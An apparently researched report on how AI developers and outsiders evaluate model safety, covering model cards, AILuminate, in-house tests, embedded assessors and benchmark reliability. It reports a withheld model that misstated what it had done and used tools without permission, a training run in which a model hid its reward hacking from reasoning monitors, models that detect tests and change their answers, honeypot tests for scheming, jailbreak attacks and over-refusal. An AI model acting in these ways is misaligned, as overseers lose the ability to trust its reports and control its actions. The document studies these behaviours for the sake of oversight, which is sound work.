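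Sensitive content, which includes toxic and otherwise harmful output, is the topic closest to what AILuminate tests. Developers and outsiders also reported on it more consistently than on any other topic. The scores for some large developers were as follows.

| Developer | Average score of its own release reports on sensitive content | Average score of third-party evaluations | Number of third-party evaluations |
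|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.80 | 2.7 | 114 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 2.7 | 205 |
| Cohere | 1.67 | 2.7 | 28 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 2.9 | 98 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 2.8 | 263 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 2.7 | 112 |

Meta's and Google's scores on sensitive content fell over time, which their averages don't show. Meta's reports scored 3 up to Llama 2 in 2023, and 1 for each later Llama release in the study. Google's score fell from 3 for PaLM 2 in 2023 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Across all developers, there is no clear trend. The average was 1.0 for models released in the third quarter of 2023, 0.55 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.36 in the third quarter of 2025.

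The scale measures how much detail a card gives, not whether its results can be compared with those of other developers. A card that gave only an AILuminate grade would probably get a 2, as would one that gave only a percentage from the developer's private test. A full account of a private test would score higher than either. The study is therefore good evidence that developers' safety reporting lacks detail, but it cannot show whether they are moving towards or away from shared benchmarks.

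In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people at commercial and non-profit developers, all of whom remained anonymous. One interviewee from a commercial developer said sensitive content was a high priority that gets "very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies averaged only 1.29 and 1.33 in their own release reports. If the interviewee is right, both test for harmful content much more than they disclose. This is one person's account, and that person may not work at either company.

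The same interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another cited regulatory compliance and risk reduction as motives. The interviews were few, and the researchers do not present them as representative. But if this attitude is common, the results of even a well-made shared test will not get into model cards unless customers or regulators ask for them.

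### Model cards beyond the largest developers

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card. The researchers searched the cards for words related to safety, using categories from NIST, and found that the cards varied greatly in quality and structure.

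A keyword search can find cards that mention violence or privacy, but a mention may be a warning to users rather than a test result. The 500 models also include many that no one would test with AILuminate, because popular downloads on Hugging Face include much more than general-purpose chatbots. The study's main relevance to adoption is that models without an AILuminate grade usually still have a card where developers could report one.

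*AI Transparency Atlas* reports that, in a set of 100 model cards, technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while categories critical to safety were often present less than half the time. The two studies used different sets of cards, and neither counted results on shared tests, but both suggest that the documentation is more useful to people who want to run a model than to people who want to judge its risks.

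Image and video generators are worse documented than chatbots. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public cards of 14 widely used generators for tests related to children, explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Several popular systems, including Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma, had no public card. Of the public cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. These companies could not have reported an AILuminate grade instead, because AILuminate's main test covers text chat.

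### Cards from autumn 2026

These surveys all cover models from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much longer cards for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 60 pages on safety, health, alignment and monitoring before the assessment of catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers misuse, user wellbeing, bias, child safety, election integrity and the behaviour of agents. Both companies report extensive safety testing, so a lack of testing does not explain why their results are hard to compare.

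The table lists tests, topics and outside testers named in the summaries or contents lists of the two companies' recent cards, as of 5 December 2026. The entries for Claude Fable 5.2 are based on the section headings in a commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Card | Date | Named in the summary or contents list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, all under cybersecurity |
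| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | HealthBench and ExploitGym; outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's "standard evaluations"; external testers, without names |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Outside tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities |

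Summaries and contents lists leave out many tests, so the table does not rule out an AILuminate grade in the body of any of these cards. A grade is unlikely, though, because MLCommons' named results are old. Unless MLCommons has since graded these models by name, OpenAI and Anthropic had no AILuminate result they were allowed to publish.

That argument applies to every current model, including Gemini 4 and the latest releases from Meta, xAI, IBM, NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers, but it is weaker evidence than a search of their cards. It also covers only AILuminate, and these developers may well report other shared safety tests. IBM's Granite cards would be a good place to look first, because IBM discloses more than anyone else and sells mainly to businesses.

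Anthropic and OpenAI both name a test called ExploitGym, but they use it for different purposes, which limits its value as a common standard. Anthropic lists it among its tests of how well Claude can carry out cyberattacks, so a high score would be worrying. OpenAI's contents list puts it under obedience to restrictions, in a test of whether the model leaves a planted temptation alone while it works on difficult problems. A high score there would be reassuring, so readers can't compare the two companies' results.

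Most of the comparisons in Anthropic's summary are also between its own models. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave a slightly lower share of harmless replies to single requests than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. This frank disclosure helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but not whether to choose Claude or GPT.

Outside testing alone does not solve this problem. The UK AI Security Institute is mentioned in connection with both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and in principle it could run the same test on both. But OpenAI's card lists the institute's work under alignment and monitoring, which AILuminate largely does not cover. The recent cards contain more signs of third-party evaluation than of shared benchmarks, which are a separate development.

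### Results that never reach a card

OpenAI released GPT-4o without any safety figures. The HELM Safety team later ran all five of its tests on the model, and MLCommons rated it "Good" on AILuminate a few weeks after that. A survey of OpenAI's launch documents would not have included these results.

Developers also publish results after release, in blog posts and papers. Of the 183 later sources in the study by Reuel and colleagues, 31 contained developers' results for their own models. A survey limited to launch-day model cards will miss these. To find them, the researchers searched each developer's website using keywords for every topic. This method is better but takes far more work, and it can still miss results that a developer describes in different words.

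Surveys of documents can't detect private runs, including AILuminate practice tests. The audit of image and video generators includes a similar warning that missing documentation does not imply missing safeguards. Whether a developer tested privately or not at all may not matter much to a customer or regulator, because a private result can't inform a purchase or an inspection. It does matter for judging the benchmark, because developers may use the test privately to find weaknesses and improve their products without anyone outside knowing.

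## Developers' own safety evaluations

Developers base their release decisions mainly on tests they design or choose themselves. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a public web page, gives results on banned content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. OpenAI describes these results as one part of how it judges a model's safety. OpenAI also uses tests of dangerous abilities, attacks by experts and studies of how the model behaves when it works on its own.

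In recent documents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, has dangerous capabilities, is honest and follows its developer's intentions. They also test how it behaves as an agent. AILuminate overlaps mainly with the refusal tests.

### What developers test

Anthropic's standard safety evaluations include single harmful requests and long conversations, plus a separate group of harmless requests to check whether the model refuses too much. Anthropic changes the set over time. In July 2026, it added a multi-turn test on elections for Claude Opus 5, which gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

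According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, some of the company's hardest prompts come from real use of its products and from people who deliberately attack the model. MLCommons had no such requests to draw on, so it had to pay suppliers to imagine what users might ask.

Public tests make up a small part of developers' own safety evaluations. For Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic used StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, along with six other groups of safeguard tests with general names such as "child safety evaluations". xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports tests using xAI's own harmful requests and jailbreak templates, as well as AgentDojo, a public test of whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can hijack an agent.

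Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much a model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards, so a higher score indicates greater danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers run these tests. For its higher biology threshold, Anthropic tested whether a model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research, using tasks from two outside organisations, SecureBio and Faculty.ai. It included "helpful-only" versions of the model, which do not refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. It then compared the scores with human results and with thresholds for ruling a danger in or out.

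Some of these tests have no answer key because they check whether a model can find unknown flaws, and a fixed benchmark can contain only flaws that its makers already know. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one of the expert-led tests behind that rating, in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser, chained them together, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

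Safety evaluation results affect whether and how a developer sells a model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber abilities, and accepts that its filters will block some harmless requests as a result.

To evaluate alignment, developers look for behaviour that nobody requested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, invented fewer facts and flattered users less, but that it was slightly easier to mislead with harmful standing instructions or by writing the beginning of its reply. Overall, Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its larger recent models.

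OpenAI tests its models with "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to misbehave while it seems unobserved. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This caveat matters because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI still overstates its conclusions, for instance that the model cannot hide messages in ordinary text.

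Some evaluations test models as agents that use tools. Anthropic gives Claude Code, its coding agent, malicious programming requests. Sonnet 5 refused these much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Google studies whether Gemini, as a coding agent, would undermine the safeguards meant to oversee it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two methods: an automated auditor that generates simulated workplaces, and honeypots built from Google's real internal code for alignment research. An outside organisation could copy the first method but would need Google's code for the second.

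Google's reporting on its own safety evaluations has expanded quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered four areas of severe risk and described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Eleven months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered loss of control from page 63 to at least page 92. AILuminate's twelve hazard categories did not change between the two reports.

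### Why the refusal figures do not give a ranking

Every developer tests refusals, so refusal results should be the easiest to compare. The table compares some recent findings, including two from outside testers.

| Model | Finding | What the testers used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of requests (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) | OpenAI's own jailbreak attempts, cybersecurity only |
| Claude Opus 5 | "High" rate of harmless replies | Anthropic's own single harmful requests |
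| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mixed results compared with Mythos 5 | Anthropic's standard evaluations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI's tests of useful work |
| Claude Fable 5 | Refused about 35% of tasks | Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows real progress between two of the company's models. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals, before OpenAI's separate filters were applied, fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures can't be used to judge whether Astra is safer than Claude, because Anthropic did not use the same jailbreaks.

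The mix of prompts alone can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical example, Model A refuses 99% of plain harmful requests and 80% of disguised ones, while Model B refuses 97% and 90%. If A's developer uses nine plain requests for every disguised one, A scores 97.1%. If B's developer uses equal numbers, B scores 93.5%. Both developers could report these results accurately and A would look safer, even though it would have scored 89.5% on B's test.

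Graders also count different things. OpenAI's 91.5% is a refusal rate, while Anthropic counts harmless replies, which can include ones that help with the safe part of a request. For example, a model that explains in general terms how burglars choose houses and then gives advice on locks has not refused, but its reply may well count as harmless. OpenAI uses a similar idea elsewhere when it credits Astra with "safely completing" unsafe requests.

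Safety test results also depend on the product around the model. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where safety instructions precede the conversation, than through the API without those instructions. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it considers higher risk. xAI offers Grok 4.20 as a single agent or a team of agents, but ran most of its safety tests on the single agent.

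Claude Fable 5 was harder still to score, because a refused request could pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers and published a blended score, while Vals AI published two scores, one with those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Refusals lowered the score because these were capability tests, but on a safety test they might have raised it. A fair comparison therefore requires testers to agree on what counts as the system, as well as to use the same prompts. MLCommons, for example, grades a complete chatbot with every setting fixed.

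### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

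*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Journal's story, gives the reasons for the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. However, it could complete harder tasks without help and wrote better.

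AILuminate would probably have missed both faults, because its single-prompt conversations give a model no task to misreport or tools to misuse. GPT-6.1 Astra could have earned a rating of Good, or even Very Good, and still have been unfit for release. OpenAI also didn't need a rival's results, because its own tests were enough to show whether the new model was worse than the old one.

The decision is good evidence that in-house tests can override a commercial plan. It is weaker evidence that they do so reliably, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result, and a developer with that control can also lower the standard. The public hears about a model that fails but has no list of those that passed narrowly. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, customers again had to rely largely on the company's judgement that the newer model was good enough.

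### What Google found in a training run

Some in-house findings concern how a developer trains its models, which no test of a finished chatbot can examine. One example from Google's work on Gemini 4 Argon concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. According to a passage from the full report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who read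 only the reasoning might have thought that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the penalised run. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

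The run was small and was not part of any production model, so it does not show that Argon hides its shortcuts. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

To obtain this result, Google needed the model's reasoning, its solutions at several points in training and a second run for comparison. AILuminate's graders assess only the final reply of a finished system, so adding more prompts would not have revealed the effect.

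### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outsiders have trouble checking developers' most informative tests because those tests depend on internal access. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded by letting independent assessors work inside their companies.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues that outside testers need to be embedded in the company to test its models meaningfully. Apollo points out that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a model may have been in use inside the company for a long time, where it could already do serious damage. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's main example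 is a breach involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what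 was removed.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out. Each has an agreed scope:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors, during training, testing and internal use.
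- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions deception, manipulation and reward hacking as behaviours that those tests should capture.
- METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, have separate assignments within the same programme, which covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

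The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn if OpenAI kept Apollo from examining something important.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

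Critics also doubt the arrangement at Anthropic, which the company compares to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

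METR can publicly contradict Anthropic, but it cannot stop a release. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. After seeing additional private material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that claim. This criticism of Anthropic's argument does not mean that the risk was high, but a reviewer controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to have published it. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR found that disclosing any of the five passages removed from another report would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to public understanding, though METR would have labelled one of the redactions differently.

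Embedded assessors do little to help compare developers. Apollo and Transluce are studying OpenAI's methods, and their reports will not include scores for Claude or Gemini. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and is in the best position to compare them, but it has different access at each. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

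### In-house tests against shared ones

In-house tests have a clear advantage for deciding whether to release a model. A developer can write a new test within weeks of an incident, without waiting for a consortium to agree on a standard. It can test the exact product it plans to sell, using real users' requests and its own code, and can examine the model during training. Developers found both the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and the silent hacking in Google's training run this way. A developer that relied on AILuminate instead would know much less about its own model.

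In-house tests can also be stricter than a shared standard, because a shared test has to suit many companies. MLCommons limited its AILuminate benchmark to prompts from naive and mildly cunning users. OpenAI and Anthropic hire or invite people to try to make their models fail, and publish some of the failures.

Shared tests are better for anyone choosing between developers, because all the developers' models are tested with the same questions and graders. Other testers can also repeat a shared test to check its results, while outsiders cannot rerun a test that depends on OpenAI's user traffic.

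The best argument for shared tests is that they limit developers' ability to choose which results to emphasize. A developer that runs fifty private tests can give most space to those on which its new model improved, without saying anything false. It can also replace a test on which its models do badly with a newer one, and have a respectable reason for doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI do report regressions, but readers cannot tell how complete the reporting is. AILuminate leaves much less room for this because its prompts are compulsory and its hazard grades are published, so a developer's main way to avoid a bad result is to opt out.

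Developers can run both their own evaluations and a shared benchmark. A company that already tests for biology, cyberattacks, deception and sabotage could add AILuminate's 12,000 single-turn prompts with little extra effort. Developers have good reason to base release decisions on their own, deeper tests instead of AILuminate, but this is a poor reason to leave a shared result out of the system card. A better reason is the age of AILuminate's grades for named models, which MLCommons could update.

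| | In-house evaluations | Shared benchmarks, with AILuminate as the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refusals, dangerous capabilities, alignment, agents and the training process | Single replies from a general-purpose chatbot in twelve hazard categories |
| Comparability | Good between one developer's models while the test stays the same; poor between developers | Good between developers, within one version and language |
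| Independence | The developer picks the tests and judges the results; embedded assessors now review part of the work | MLCommons runs the official test; developers' employees help to design it, and providers can opt out |
| Freshness | New tests appear with new models and after incidents | The newest system with a named grade dates from November 2024 |
| Disclosure | The developer decides what to publish; embedded assessors publish their own reports, subject to redactions | Named official grades are public; most prompts, the exact panel of graders and all practice results are not |

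## Studies of how far benchmark scores can be trusted

A shared safety test helps buyers choose between developers only if its grades are accurate enough to tell their products apart. If the grades were mostly noise, developers would have good reason to leave them out of model cards.

### The margin of error on an AILuminate grade

An AILuminate grade can change with the sample of prompts, variation in the chatbot's replies and mistakes by the grader models. Ghosh and colleagues found that the graders' mistakes were the largest of these three sources of error.

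Most of these mistakes are false alarms, because MLCommons designed the panel to miss as few harmful replies as possible. A chatbot's measured violation rate is therefore probably higher than its true rate. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects grades much less, because the panel also raises false alarms about the reference system.

That argument is only partly right. Suppose the reference system violates the standard on 120 prompts and another chatbot on 240. The true ratio is 2, so the chatbot should be rated Fair. If the panel adds 180 false alarms to each count, the counts become 300 and 420, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the chatbot is rated Good. False alarms move every ratio towards 1, which makes systems look more alike than they are.

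The reference does not protect the top grade from the panel's errors, because that grade allows at most 12 violating replies however other systems perform. If the panel wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe replies, a perfectly safe chatbot would have 24 replies counted as violating and miss an Excellent. This could be one reason no system on the English list has earned one.

The choice of prompts affects the hazard grades more than the overall grade. Suppose a chatbot gives violating replies to 1.25% of prompts when the reference rate is 1%. By a standard statistical estimate, most sets of 12,000 similar prompts would produce between 126 and 174 violating replies, all within the range for a Good. In one hazard category, with only 1,000 prompts, the count would usually fall between 6 and 20. A Fair starts at 15 violating replies in that category, so the chatbot could get a Good on one set of prompts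 and a Fair on another.

Hazard grades can also mislead because MLCommons files each violation under the category of the prompt, even if the reply is harmful in a different way. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a prompt about defamation that draws a reply containing no defamation but helping with a non-violent crime. The developer would see a worse defamation grade and might try to fix the wrong problem.

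Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades and widens as systems get worse. A buyer therefore has little reason to rely on the difference between a Good and a Very Good. The difference between a Very Good and a Poor is much more reliable, because the Poor system's measured rate is at least six times as high.

### How BenchRisk scores benchmarks

Other safety benchmarks have similar problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. The most useful source for comparing AILuminate with other tests is *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a scoring system called BenchRisk and applies it to 26 benchmarks.

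They collected 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, estimated by experts, and a starting likelihood of 1. Each precaution removes a share of the severity, the likelihood or both. Their effects multiply, so two precautions that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. A benchmark earns points for the risk it removes:

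points = (severity × likelihood before precautions) − (severity × likelihood after precautions)

One of the failures, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the test as often as they like. AILuminate limits on-demand testing, which cuts the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate scores the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such limit and scores zero. AILuminate's score may be too high, because developers can still repeat the practice test.

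McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the benchmark has removed all known risk. The areas are correctness (bias in the results), comprehensiveness (how well the questions cover the intended use), consistency (whether a score is stable), intelligibility (whether users can understand the score), and longevity (whether scores stay meaningful over time, for instance after developers have had a chance to train on the questions).

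| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (reasoning puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MLCommons' version 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 |
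| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (attacks on a model) | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |

AILuminate has the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks. Its scores for longevity, correctness and consistency more than doubled between version 0.5 and version 1.0, while comprehensiveness rose by only three points. Much of its lead comes from keeping its data secret. Most of the other benchmarks are academic projects, and academics have strong incentives to publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Withholding the data protects AILuminate's grades but also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

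One reason to discount AILuminate's lead is that six of BenchRisk's eleven authors, including McGregor, are also AILuminate authors. Another is that the scores depend on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which is moderate agreement by the usual statistical measure. BenchRisk also gives credit for precautions that a benchmark's authors describe and does not check the grades against an independent measure of safety, so a mean of 74 indicates that a test is carefully designed, but not that 74% of its grades are right.

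### Tests that almost every model passes

A well-designed test can still stop being useful if every model does well on it, which is known as saturation. HELM Safety, Stanford's suite of five safety tests, is largely saturated. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four HELM Safety tests that might measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. It counted a reply as a pass only if both of HELM's grader models gave it full marks. Even so, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the four: AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful half of XSTest. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so a two-point difference between models may come from two replies.

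AILuminate should saturate more slowly, because its grades depend on ratios of violation rates. Two chatbots that violate on 0.5% and 1% of prompts would score almost the same on HELM's scale but could be a grade apart on AILuminate. But as models improve and real violations become rarer, the panel's false alarms will make up a larger share of the violations counted. MLCommons would then need a more accurate panel to keep the grades meaningful.

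Harder prompts also help separate models. In its draft jailbreak test, MLCommons added attacks to prompts that models normally refuse. None of the 39 unnamed systems did better under attack. Most dropped by one grade, six dropped by two, and none scored above Good. Even a Good is not very reassuring, because the scale published with the results allows violating replies to as many as 23% of prompts. The baseline prompts came from MLCommons' public demo set, so some developers may have trained on them, which would make the drop look larger.

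A fixed set of attacks also has limits. In an exploratory study for AILuminate, the testing company PRISM Eval let a program adapt its attacks to the model it was testing. Ghosh and colleagues report that the attacks' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often did worse on another, which makes it difficult to write one list of prompts that is equally hard for every developer's system.

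### What refusal tests measure

HarmBench, the fourth test in Stewart and colleagues' study, still separates models, with an average pass rate of 0.67, but its score combines separate abilities rather than measuring a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers used the results of 81 models to predict answers they had held back. Their predictions were clearly better when they treated direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text as tests of three separate abilities. Two models with the same HarmBench score can therefore have quite different weaknesses.

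Researchers have applied item response theory, a method from human testing, to AI models. It treats each model as a test-taker and estimates the model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An adaptive test can then use these estimates and a model's answers so far to pick the question that will reveal most about that model.

The largest study of this kind for safety covers eight benchmarks and 192 models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, worked with two senior researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation between models:

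- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose results were very similar, and a newer test called AHB. It also covers OR-Bench-Hard, in reverse, because that test rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a test of health questions.

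A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in scores, so the eight tests do not measure one general safety quality. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. A developer could raise its average on a suite with several refusal tests by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, which would make the model less helpful to users. AILuminate has no harmless prompts that would reveal this. It was not among the eight tests, so it is unknown which factors its grades reflect.

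The study also found that many questions are redundant. About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. This cuts the cost by 97% to 99%, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving these tests out of a model card. The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks in longer tests, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A short test can only reproduce the result of the long one, however, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether either predicts safety in real use.

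Other work raises doubts about whether some safety benchmarks belong in that category. *BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found that BBQ and WMDP (a test of dangerous knowledge) were both more closely linked to general reasoning than to safety. A model can do badly on BBQ partly because it loses track of who is who in a question. Both tests are among the nine on Stanford HAI's list of safety and responsibility benchmarks, so a developer can report a result under that heading that largely reflects reasoning.

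Some answer keys are also wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors in the safety questions of RM-Bench, which tests models that judge other models' replies. One question asked why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The key rated a reply with an invented slang explanation above one that pointed out that the question made no sense.

### When models recognise the test

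All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way for a tester as for a user. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Faking* that a reasoning model sometimes recognised a standard safety test without any hints and changed its behaviour. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. The rise has not been steady, though. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it might be in an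 alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so these figures could understate awareness.

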